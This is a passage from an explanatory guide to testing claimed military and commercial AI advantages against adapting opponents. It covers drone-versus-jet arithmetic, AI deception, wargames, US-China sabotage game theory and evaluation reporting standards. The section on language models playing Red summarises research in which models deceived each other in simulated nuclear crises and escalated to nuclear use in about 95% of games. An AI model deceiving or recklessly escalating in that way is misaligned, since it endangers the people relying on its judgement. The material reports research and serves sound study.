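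With *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, the jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500. The drones win with √92,500, or about 304, left, having lost about 646 to destroy all 300 jets. Nine to one is the ratio of a jet's kill rate to a drone's. ScienceBlog describes the jets as killing nine aircraft for each one they lose, which can't match the model, because 300 such jets could destroy 2,700 drones.

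Now suppose the jets' owner responds by splitting the attack into two waves of 475 drones, perhaps by striking the drones' bases or moving its own bases, and nothing else changes. The first wave reduces the jets from 300 to about 255 and the second to about 200, and all 950 drones are lost. Jamming that halved the rate at which drones shot down jets would give the same result.

| Drones sent | How they arrive | Winner | Winner's aircraft left |
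|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | All at once | Drones | 304 |
| 950 | Two equal waves | Jets | 200 |
| 1,300 | Two equal waves | Drones | 187 |

The last row adds the drone owner's reply. In RAND's cost comparison, as ScienceBlog reports it, a crewed Chinese J-20 costs about 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. If the jets cost as much as a J-20, then 1,300 drones cost as much as about 277 jets, so the drone owner still wins with the smaller budget. The argument for quantity therefore holds in this case, but it would fail if AI improved the jets enough. To match a jet *k* times as lethal, the other side needs √*k* drones for each jet, and those drones cost more than the jet once *k* passes 4.7², or about 22.

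RAND's team thought nine to one was probably near the limit of what quality can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. Their evidence was the German Me 262 of 1945, the first jet fighter in service, which had roughly that advantage over the American P-51. One aircraft from one war is weak evidence for a limit. The model also leaves out range, fuel, ammunition and luck, and assumes that crews fight to the last aircraft. It helps find the assumption on which a result depends, but an evaluator who wants to know who would win needs evidence about whether the drones can all arrive together.

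### Whether AI will expose everything

Forecasts that sensors would end concealment are older than modern AI. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, quote an American admiral who predicted around 2000 that commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". Twenty years later this had not happened, but a more recent essay still contained the prediction that with quantum sensors "there will be nowhere to hide".

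Geist and Blumenthal argue that AI may help the hider at least as much as the finder. A finder has to combine reports from satellites, drones, radios and social media into one picture, and the programs that do this perform much worse when there is a lot of clutter. A hider knows where its own forces are and what they look like to a sensor, so it can train a program to produce false signals that resemble them or to make the real signals look like nonsense. Geist and Blumenthal call a system that plans such deception automatically a "fog of war machine".

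RAND's later study adds the mathematical argument that combining the reports is an NP-hard problem, so no known method can guarantee the exact answer quickly as the number of reports grows. ScienceBlog presents this as a reason even unlimited processing power would not be enough. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a finder rarely needs the exact answer and approximate methods solve many NP-hard problems well in practice. RAND's stronger argument is that no computer can analyse information it doesn't have.

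The fate of the 100 missile launchers depends heavily on the quality of the deception. If their owner adds 400 convincing decoys, an attacker with 300 missiles can hit only 60% of the targets, and about 40 launchers escape without being aimed at. But if AI lets the attacker rule out nine decoys in ten, only 140 targets remain, and the attacker has two missiles for each. Because either side's progress can decide the outcome, tests should have a hiding team and a finding team improve their systems in turn.

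Supporters of deception also acknowledge its drawbacks. Decoys and false radio traffic take people and money away from fighting, and a deception the enemy sees through is worse than none. Deception also doesn't protect a force from attacks that hit it. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* takes both sides of the dispute seriously. It sums up AI's role in the short to medium term as "find and fool", because AI finds hidden objects faster than people do and is also easy to deceive.

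Evidence from drone warfare supports the same conclusion. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Antonio Calcara and colleagues, 2022) examined the fighting in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, and found that drones did well mainly against forces with outdated or badly used air defences. Competent defenders could find and shoot them down while staying hidden themselves. This contradicted many commentators, who had concluded that drones now favoured attackers and let weak armies beat strong ones. Both armies in Ukraine have since used small attack drones in enormous quantities. The article can't settle how well troops can hide from those, because its cases mostly involved medium-sized drones in small numbers, but its method of asking how skilled the losing side was still applies.

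### How to run a free-play exercise, and how to spoil one

In a free-play exercise, the opposing team, usually called Red, may choose its own actions, including unexpected ones. A control group sets the scenario, decides what each side can see and works out the results of their moves. It should record the plans before play begins and keep Red's plans from the other team, Blue. It also has to decide in advance which moves to forbid, such as those that merely exploit an error in the simulation.

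The best-known failure is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise that cost about $250 million and combined live troops with computer simulation. It was meant to test new ideas about using superior information to win quickly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He used messengers instead of radio, so Blue, the American side, could learn little by listening in. He also attacked first, and the simulation recorded the loss of more than a dozen American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

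The organisers restored the ships and continued, because thousands of troops were waiting to practise their part and would have learned nothing from an exercise that ended in its first days. But they also began to restrict Red, telling it to expose some of its air defences and not to fire on certain aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up his command in protest. Blue won, and the military later acknowledged in its own report that constraints on Red had in effect scripted the outcome.

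A team that tries a new plan ten times, restoring its ships after each defeat, may learn a great deal, so restarting didn't by itself spoil the test. The problem was that the organisers limited Red's choices and still treated Blue's victory as support for the new ideas. They could have reported the first attack as a free-play result and the rest as training.

Van Riper's success is also limited as evidence. It happened once, in a simulation that may have made the ships easier to hit than real ones. It showed that Blue's plan had a weakness worth investigating, but not how often a real opponent would find that weakness or succeed in using it.

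### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has used a different kind of exercise to study how governments might react to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In discussions led by a simulated national security adviser, the players had to recommend a course of action for the US president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

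The players disagreed about whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, some of which could have destabilised relations with China, and were ready to bypass normal government procedures. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage was real and would last.

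RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a report on the Societal Warfare scenario, covers a second series of seven two-hour games about public unrest, held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited anger about AI and ended in attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. A state with better AI could lose some of its advantage to such a campaign, even if its rival didn't build a better model.

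In both series, RAND's scenario supplied China's moves while the players acted for the United States. The exercises tested American reactions to a fixed opponent and can't show how China would respond to those reactions. They are useful for revealing options that planners have missed and beliefs they hold without noticing.

Wargames can't supply probabilities. Even if all six groups had recommended sabotage, concluding that the true rate was above about 60% would require treating them as a random sample. But RAND chose the players and gave every group the same facts, so the six results mostly reflect one scenario and one kind of participant. A different briefing on how quickly China could catch up might have changed all six. The wargame designer Peter Perla said in a speech posted by The Dupuy Institute that he used to insist wargames produce insights and questions, never predictions. He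 later became less dogmatic. A game may support a modest prediction if its results agree with other games and with independent evidence.

### Language models as the opposing team

Skilled players are expensive, and few have time for dozens of games. A language model can play Red, the opposing side, a thousand times overnight, which would let researchers vary the scenario and look for unusual moves. However, the model may not play like a real opponent.

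In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what the other side believed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model chose to give way. Human leaders have used no nuclear weapons in the several nuclear crises since 1945, although the simulated crises may have been harder to escape.

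The choice of model matters too. When Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave several models hundreds of foreign-policy scenarios, some recommended escalation much more often than others. The models also tended to recommend less forceful action when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain. A model with that tendency would be a poor choice to play China or Russia in a test of American plans.

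An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with teams of human players, 214 national security experts in all, in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models made many of the same choices as the human teams but were more aggressive in some respects. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change its choices. Real opponents vary a lot, so a Red team whose members all think alike could miss an important move.

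The Council on Foreign Relations found that instructions can reduce a model's aggression. This helps the model's owner but is a problem for the evaluator, who can make the opponent reckless or timid by changing one sentence of the instructions. A thousand games would then show precisely how the model behaves under that sentence, but very little about Beijing or Moscow.

For now, language models are better at suggesting moves than at estimating how likely those moves are. Evaluators could have several models propose responses to a new weapon, ask experts to remove the impossible ones, and give the rest to a human Red team. They could also measure how many of the successful moves from past human games each model finds without having seen the records. A model that found eight of ten would be worth using widely. If a model found only two, its failure to find a weakness in a plan would provide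 little reassurance.

### When rivals respond to the expectation

Rivals may act before the advantage appears. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that fears a strategic monopoly to sabotage the leading project by degrading its training runs or, in extreme cases, attacking its data centres. They think the threat alone could deter a bid for dominance, and call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a leader is four months ahead, a single act of sabotage that delays it by four months removes the lead.

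For this to work, the rival has to know about the project and reach it in time, and both sides have to treat sabotage as something short of war. A secret project spread over many sites would be harder to find and reach in time. The second condition has a partial precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so a state may not pre-empt a rival even when it has the means.

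*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the choice facing the United States and China as a game. In the first version, mutual cooperation produces the most growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding wonder weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable, while adding risks that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control of AI, can make cooperation possible.

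Invented numbers show why. Each cell gives the American result and then the Chinese.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from cooperation. Sabotage is better for the United States either way, and the same holds for China, so both sabotage and get 1. Now suppose that sabotage by either country creates a shared danger that takes 2 units from each country.

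| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **United States sabotages** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Each country now does best to cooperate if the other cooperates, but still does best to sabotage if the other sabotages. With these numbers, each should cooperate only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. Shared danger therefore makes an agreement possible but isn't enough to produce one. Inspections or a record of kept promises help because they change what each side expects of the other. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) suggests building on the two countries' November 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

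*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's breakthrough instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces. A rival would then gain less from reaching AGI first, and the United States would have less reason to panic if that happened.

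Frelinger and Mueller want to make American AI projects resilient, which conflicts with MAIM's reliance on each side's projects staying vulnerable to sabotage. If only the United States succeeded, China might see resilience as cover for a bid for dominance and act before the protection was complete. If both countries could withstand the other's breakthroughs, neither would need to sabotage anything. The outcome depends partly on how quickly each side can protect itself. A wargame with a Chinese team free to choose its own moves could explore that better than another scripted scenario.

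## Reaching a verdict and reporting it

The tests described so far give an evaluator several results, including a success rate when nobody resists, a lower one against an opponent who has adapted, and estimates of when the countermeasure and the competitor will arrive. A short calculation can combine them.

### One calculation

The figures in this example are invented. An insurer's old method catches 40% of fraudulent claims. A new AI tool catches 80% of the fraudulent claims in the insurer's files, but only 55% of those written by people who have studied the tool. The evaluator expects fraudsters to adapt three months after the insurer starts using the tool, and a rival insurer to have the same tool after six months.

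The tool gains 40 percentage points over the old method for three months and 15 points for the other nine, so the average gain over the year is

(3 × 40 + 9 × 15) / 12 = 21 points.

The rival's purchase doesn't change this figure, because the insurer still catches more fraud than it used to. But it does end the insurer's lead. Counting only the months before the rival catches up, the average is

(3 × 40 + 3 × 15) / 12 = 14 points.

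The first figure helps the insurer decide whether the tool is worth buying, and the second shows how far the tool puts the insurer ahead. The static test alone would have suggested 40 points for both.

The date of the countermeasure is the least certain number here, so the table varies it.

| Fraudsters adapt after | Average gain over the old method | Counting only months before the rival has the tool |
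|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17 points | 10 points |
| 3 months | 21 points | 14 points |
| 6 months | 28 points | 20 points |
| 9 months | 34 points | 20 points |

According to AISI, government institutes that met in July 2026 still considered what to measure first an open question. In this example, the answer depends on the decision being made. The gain over the old method varies by 17 points with the date of the countermeasure and doesn't depend on the rival's date. The lead over the rival depends about equally on both dates, and would range from 10 to 21 points if the rival took anywhere from three to twelve months.

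A wide range is worth narrowing only if doing so could change the insurer's decision. Suppose the insurer receives £5 million of fraudulent claims a year, so each percentage point is worth £50,000. If the tool costs £900,000 a year, it has to gain 18 points to pay for itself, which it will do if fraudsters take at least six weeks to adapt. The insurer should therefore find out how quickly fraudsters adapted to its last change of method. If the tool costs £600,000 a year, it needs to gain only 12 points. The tool would gain 15 even if fraudsters adapted on the first day, so their speed doesn't affect the decision.

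Putting an average date into the formula can also mislead. If fraudsters are equally likely to adapt after one month or after nine, the average is five months, which gives a lead of 18 points. But the lead would be either 10 or 20 points, for an average of 15. The lead stops growing once the rival has the tool, so late adaptation adds less to the lead than early adaptation takes away.

### What the calculation leaves out

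The insurer will probably improve the tool after fraudsters adapt. If a new version restores the 80% rate for the last five months of the year, the average gain over the old method rises from 21 points to 32. Fraudsters may then adapt again, and only a test with several rounds of adaptation can show which side is likely to benefit.

A yearly average also understates a short advantage that decides a contest. An army that wins a war in its first two months has the full 40-point gain for as long as it needs it, whatever happens in month three. In such cases the evaluator should average over the length of the contest. A similar problem arises when attempts are unevenly spread over the year. If 70% of the year's fraudulent claims arrive in the first three months, the gain per claim is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 15, or about 33 points.

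The example treats the countermeasure as a sudden change and leaves out fraudsters who give up. If half of all fraudsters stopped sending false claims, the insurer would save a lot of money, but the share of fraud it catches might not change.

### What each side has to show

Anyone who claims an advantage has to show how the tool performs against a capable opponent who can choose how to respond. The insurer's old files cannot provide this evidence. The test needs people who know how the tool works, have roughly the resources of real fraudsters, and have proved they can find weaknesses by finding planted faults.

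A static test can sometimes settle the question by itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, evaluators should state, preferably before the test, which scores would rule a capability in or out. In one example, a score below 60% on an easy test is strong evidence that the model lacks a skill, but a higher score only justifies more testing. Similarly, if the insurer's tool had caught only 42% of the old fraudulent claims in the static test, the insurer could have rejected it at once, since fraudsters would be unlikely to make it work better. A result of 80% justifies an adaptive test.

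A sceptic who says that fraudsters will adapt has to say how, at what cost and how soon. Suppose a false claim pays £1,000 if it gets through. An ordinary false claim gets past the tool 20% of the time, so it is worth £200 on average. An adapted one gets through 45% of the time and is worth £450. Fraudsters will therefore pay up to £250 a claim to adapt, or somewhat more if they also fear prosecution. If the forged paperwork needed to adapt costs £400, few will bother, and the insurer will keep most of its 40-point gain.

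The delay matters even if fraudsters eventually cancel out the tool's whole improvement. If they pushed the tool back to the old 40% after three months, the insurer would still have gained an average of 10 percentage points over the year.

Sometimes neither side has this evidence. The verdict may then be only that the gain is between zero and 40 points. The insurer still has to decide, and it could sign a three-month contract instead of a three-year one while it finds out more.

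### What a report must state

Readers can check a verdict only if they know what it is based on. The table continues the invented example, whose verdict is that the tool is worth £900,000 a year. The report would also state the full claim, in the six-blank form given earlier.

| The report must state | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Static and adaptive results, side by side | 80% of 400 old claims, 55% of 200 adapted claims |
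| Threat model | Organised fraudsters who know how the tool works but cannot see its scores |
| Opponent's budget and skill | Four teams with four weeks and £20,000 each, which found 8 of 10 planted faults |
| Costs to each side | Insurer: £900,000 a year and delays to 2% of honest claims. Fraudsters: about £50 a claim |
| Number of runs | 50 adapted claims from each team, with catch rates of 44%, 50%, 60% and 66% |
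| Conflicts of interest | The tool's maker paid for the test but could not change the report |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027, or the next version of the tool if that comes first |
| What would overturn the verdict | A catch rate below 51% on adapted claims, or a response within six weeks |

The entry on runs shows that this verdict is uncertain. If the 200 claims were independent, the true rate against adapted fraud would probably lie between 48% and 62%, and the tool stops paying for itself below 51%. But claims from the same team resemble one another, and if the evaluator treats the test as four results, one from each team, the range widens to between 39% and 71%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can mix up different notions of performance and misjudge uncertainty. Here, the narrow range describes how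 well the tool does against these four teams, while the wide one is a better guide to how it would do against fraudsters in general.

### How published standards compare

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 outside experts and settled on 28 criteria for the reports that companies publish with their models. Canada's industry department published a shorter set of recommendations for evaluators of all kinds, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

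| Item | McCaslin and colleagues | ISED |
|---|---|---|
| Static and adaptive results | Results under other test conditions, if any | Whether the test concerns ordinary or hostile use |
| Threat model | Type of actor, route to harm and capability needed | The risk tested and the context of use |
| Opponent's budget and skill | Effort spent on getting round safeguards | Not listed |
| Costs to each side | Not listed | Not listed |
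| Number of runs | Yes, with a measure of uncertainty | Confidence intervals |
| Conflicts of interest | Not listed | Yes |
| Expiry date | A forecast for the next 3–6 months | Not listed |
| What would overturn the verdict | Yes, and whether evaluators registered it in advance | Not listed |

The gaps are understandable, because both documents are mainly about what a model can do, and a claim of advantage also depends on how other people respond. McCaslin and colleagues designed their standard for fixed sets of test questions and say that it isn't sufficient for adversarial testing. They also note that a report can meet every criterion while describing a highly flawed evaluation. The standard only ensures that outsiders have enough detail to notice the flaws.

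Nine countries and the European Union have begun to agree on common practice, starting with the easier cases. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that a computer can grade, but not adversarial testing, tests of AI agents or the interpretation of results. It notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results carry over to real conditions. An evaluator can hardly show external validity without an adaptive test if opponents will respond.

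#### Conflicts of interest

Companies often choose and pay the people who test their products. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between AI companies and outside evaluators, who have no uniform set of rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluation organisations should not belong to the leading AI companies, do other significant business with them or accept any reward that depends on the findings.

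Such rules can miss less direct pressures. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises an earlier standard from the same forum for overlooking recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that it cannot address an evaluator's fear of losing access to the next model after a harsh report. Evaluators could disclose the jobs and offers in a sentence or two, but disclosure won't remove the fear. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that companies pay into a common fund. This would make an evaluator's verdict less dependent on one company's money, but the evaluator would still need that company's permission to test its next model.

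Sceptics can also have conflicts of interest. A firm that checks insurance claims by hand would gain from a report that the tool fails, so its experts should disclose this when they predict how fraudsters will adapt.

### Expiry dates

A verdict about an advantage applies to a particular version of a system and a particular state of its opponents. After the verdict's expiry date, readers should not rely on it without a new test, though the system may still work.

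Different statements in one report can need different expiry dates. The insurer's 80% catch rate should expire after a month if that is the earliest fraudsters could plausibly adapt. The 55% rate already allows for one response by fraudsters, so it may last longer, until they find a better one or the maker changes the tool.

Knowing the half-life of a similar advantage can help the evaluator set a verdict's expiry date. A 40-point advantage with a half-life of ten weeks falls below 30 points after about four weeks, so a verdict that the advantage exceeds 30 points should expire within a month. A verdict that it exceeds 10 points could stand for 20 weeks.

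McCaslin and colleagues come closest to this idea. They ask developers to predict how much a model's performance might improve with better tools and techniques over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if anyone will be able to download the model. But these forecasts concern the model's own abilities, and a verdict about advantage also has to account for how opponents and competitors change.

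Sceptical verdicts need expiry dates as much as favourable ones do. In June 2025, neither army in Ukraine was using AI-guided drones at scale, but by 2026 that was no longer true. A ministry still relying on the 2025 finding would have underestimated the technology.

Very short expiry dates can leave gaps between verdicts. If an adaptive test takes two months and its verdict lasts one, even an owner who tests without a break will have a current result only half the time. A smaller check can fill the gap. For example, one team could spend two days a month looking for new weaknesses, with a full test only if it finds something.

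### What to keep back

An adaptive test produces a list of ways to beat the system, which its owner will want to keep from opponents. ISED recommends deciding separately what to release to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar division. Main findings and the study's limitations are public, trusted networks also see the full threat model and detailed methods, and specific vulnerabilities stay private.

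In the insurer's case, the public report could state that four teams reduced the catch rate to 55% in four weeks for £20,000 each. Regulators and other insurers might learn what kind of response worked. Only the maker needs the actual claims that got through.

Even the public version helps fraudsters a little, because they learn from it that a search for a weakness is likely to succeed. Soviet scientists benefited similarly from knowing that an atomic bomb would work. If a weakness is easy to find once people know it exists, the evaluator may have to delay the adaptive result until the maker has repaired the tool. The static result should wait as well, since publishing the 80% figure alone would mislead buyers.

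Secrecy also gives owners an excuse to hide embarrassing results. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The statement would be most useful if the body confirmed that the hidden details exist and said whether they support the verdict. Setting a date for releasing the details would also help. Researchers who find software faults often give the maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish, and an evaluator could set a similar limit for weaknesses the owner can repair.
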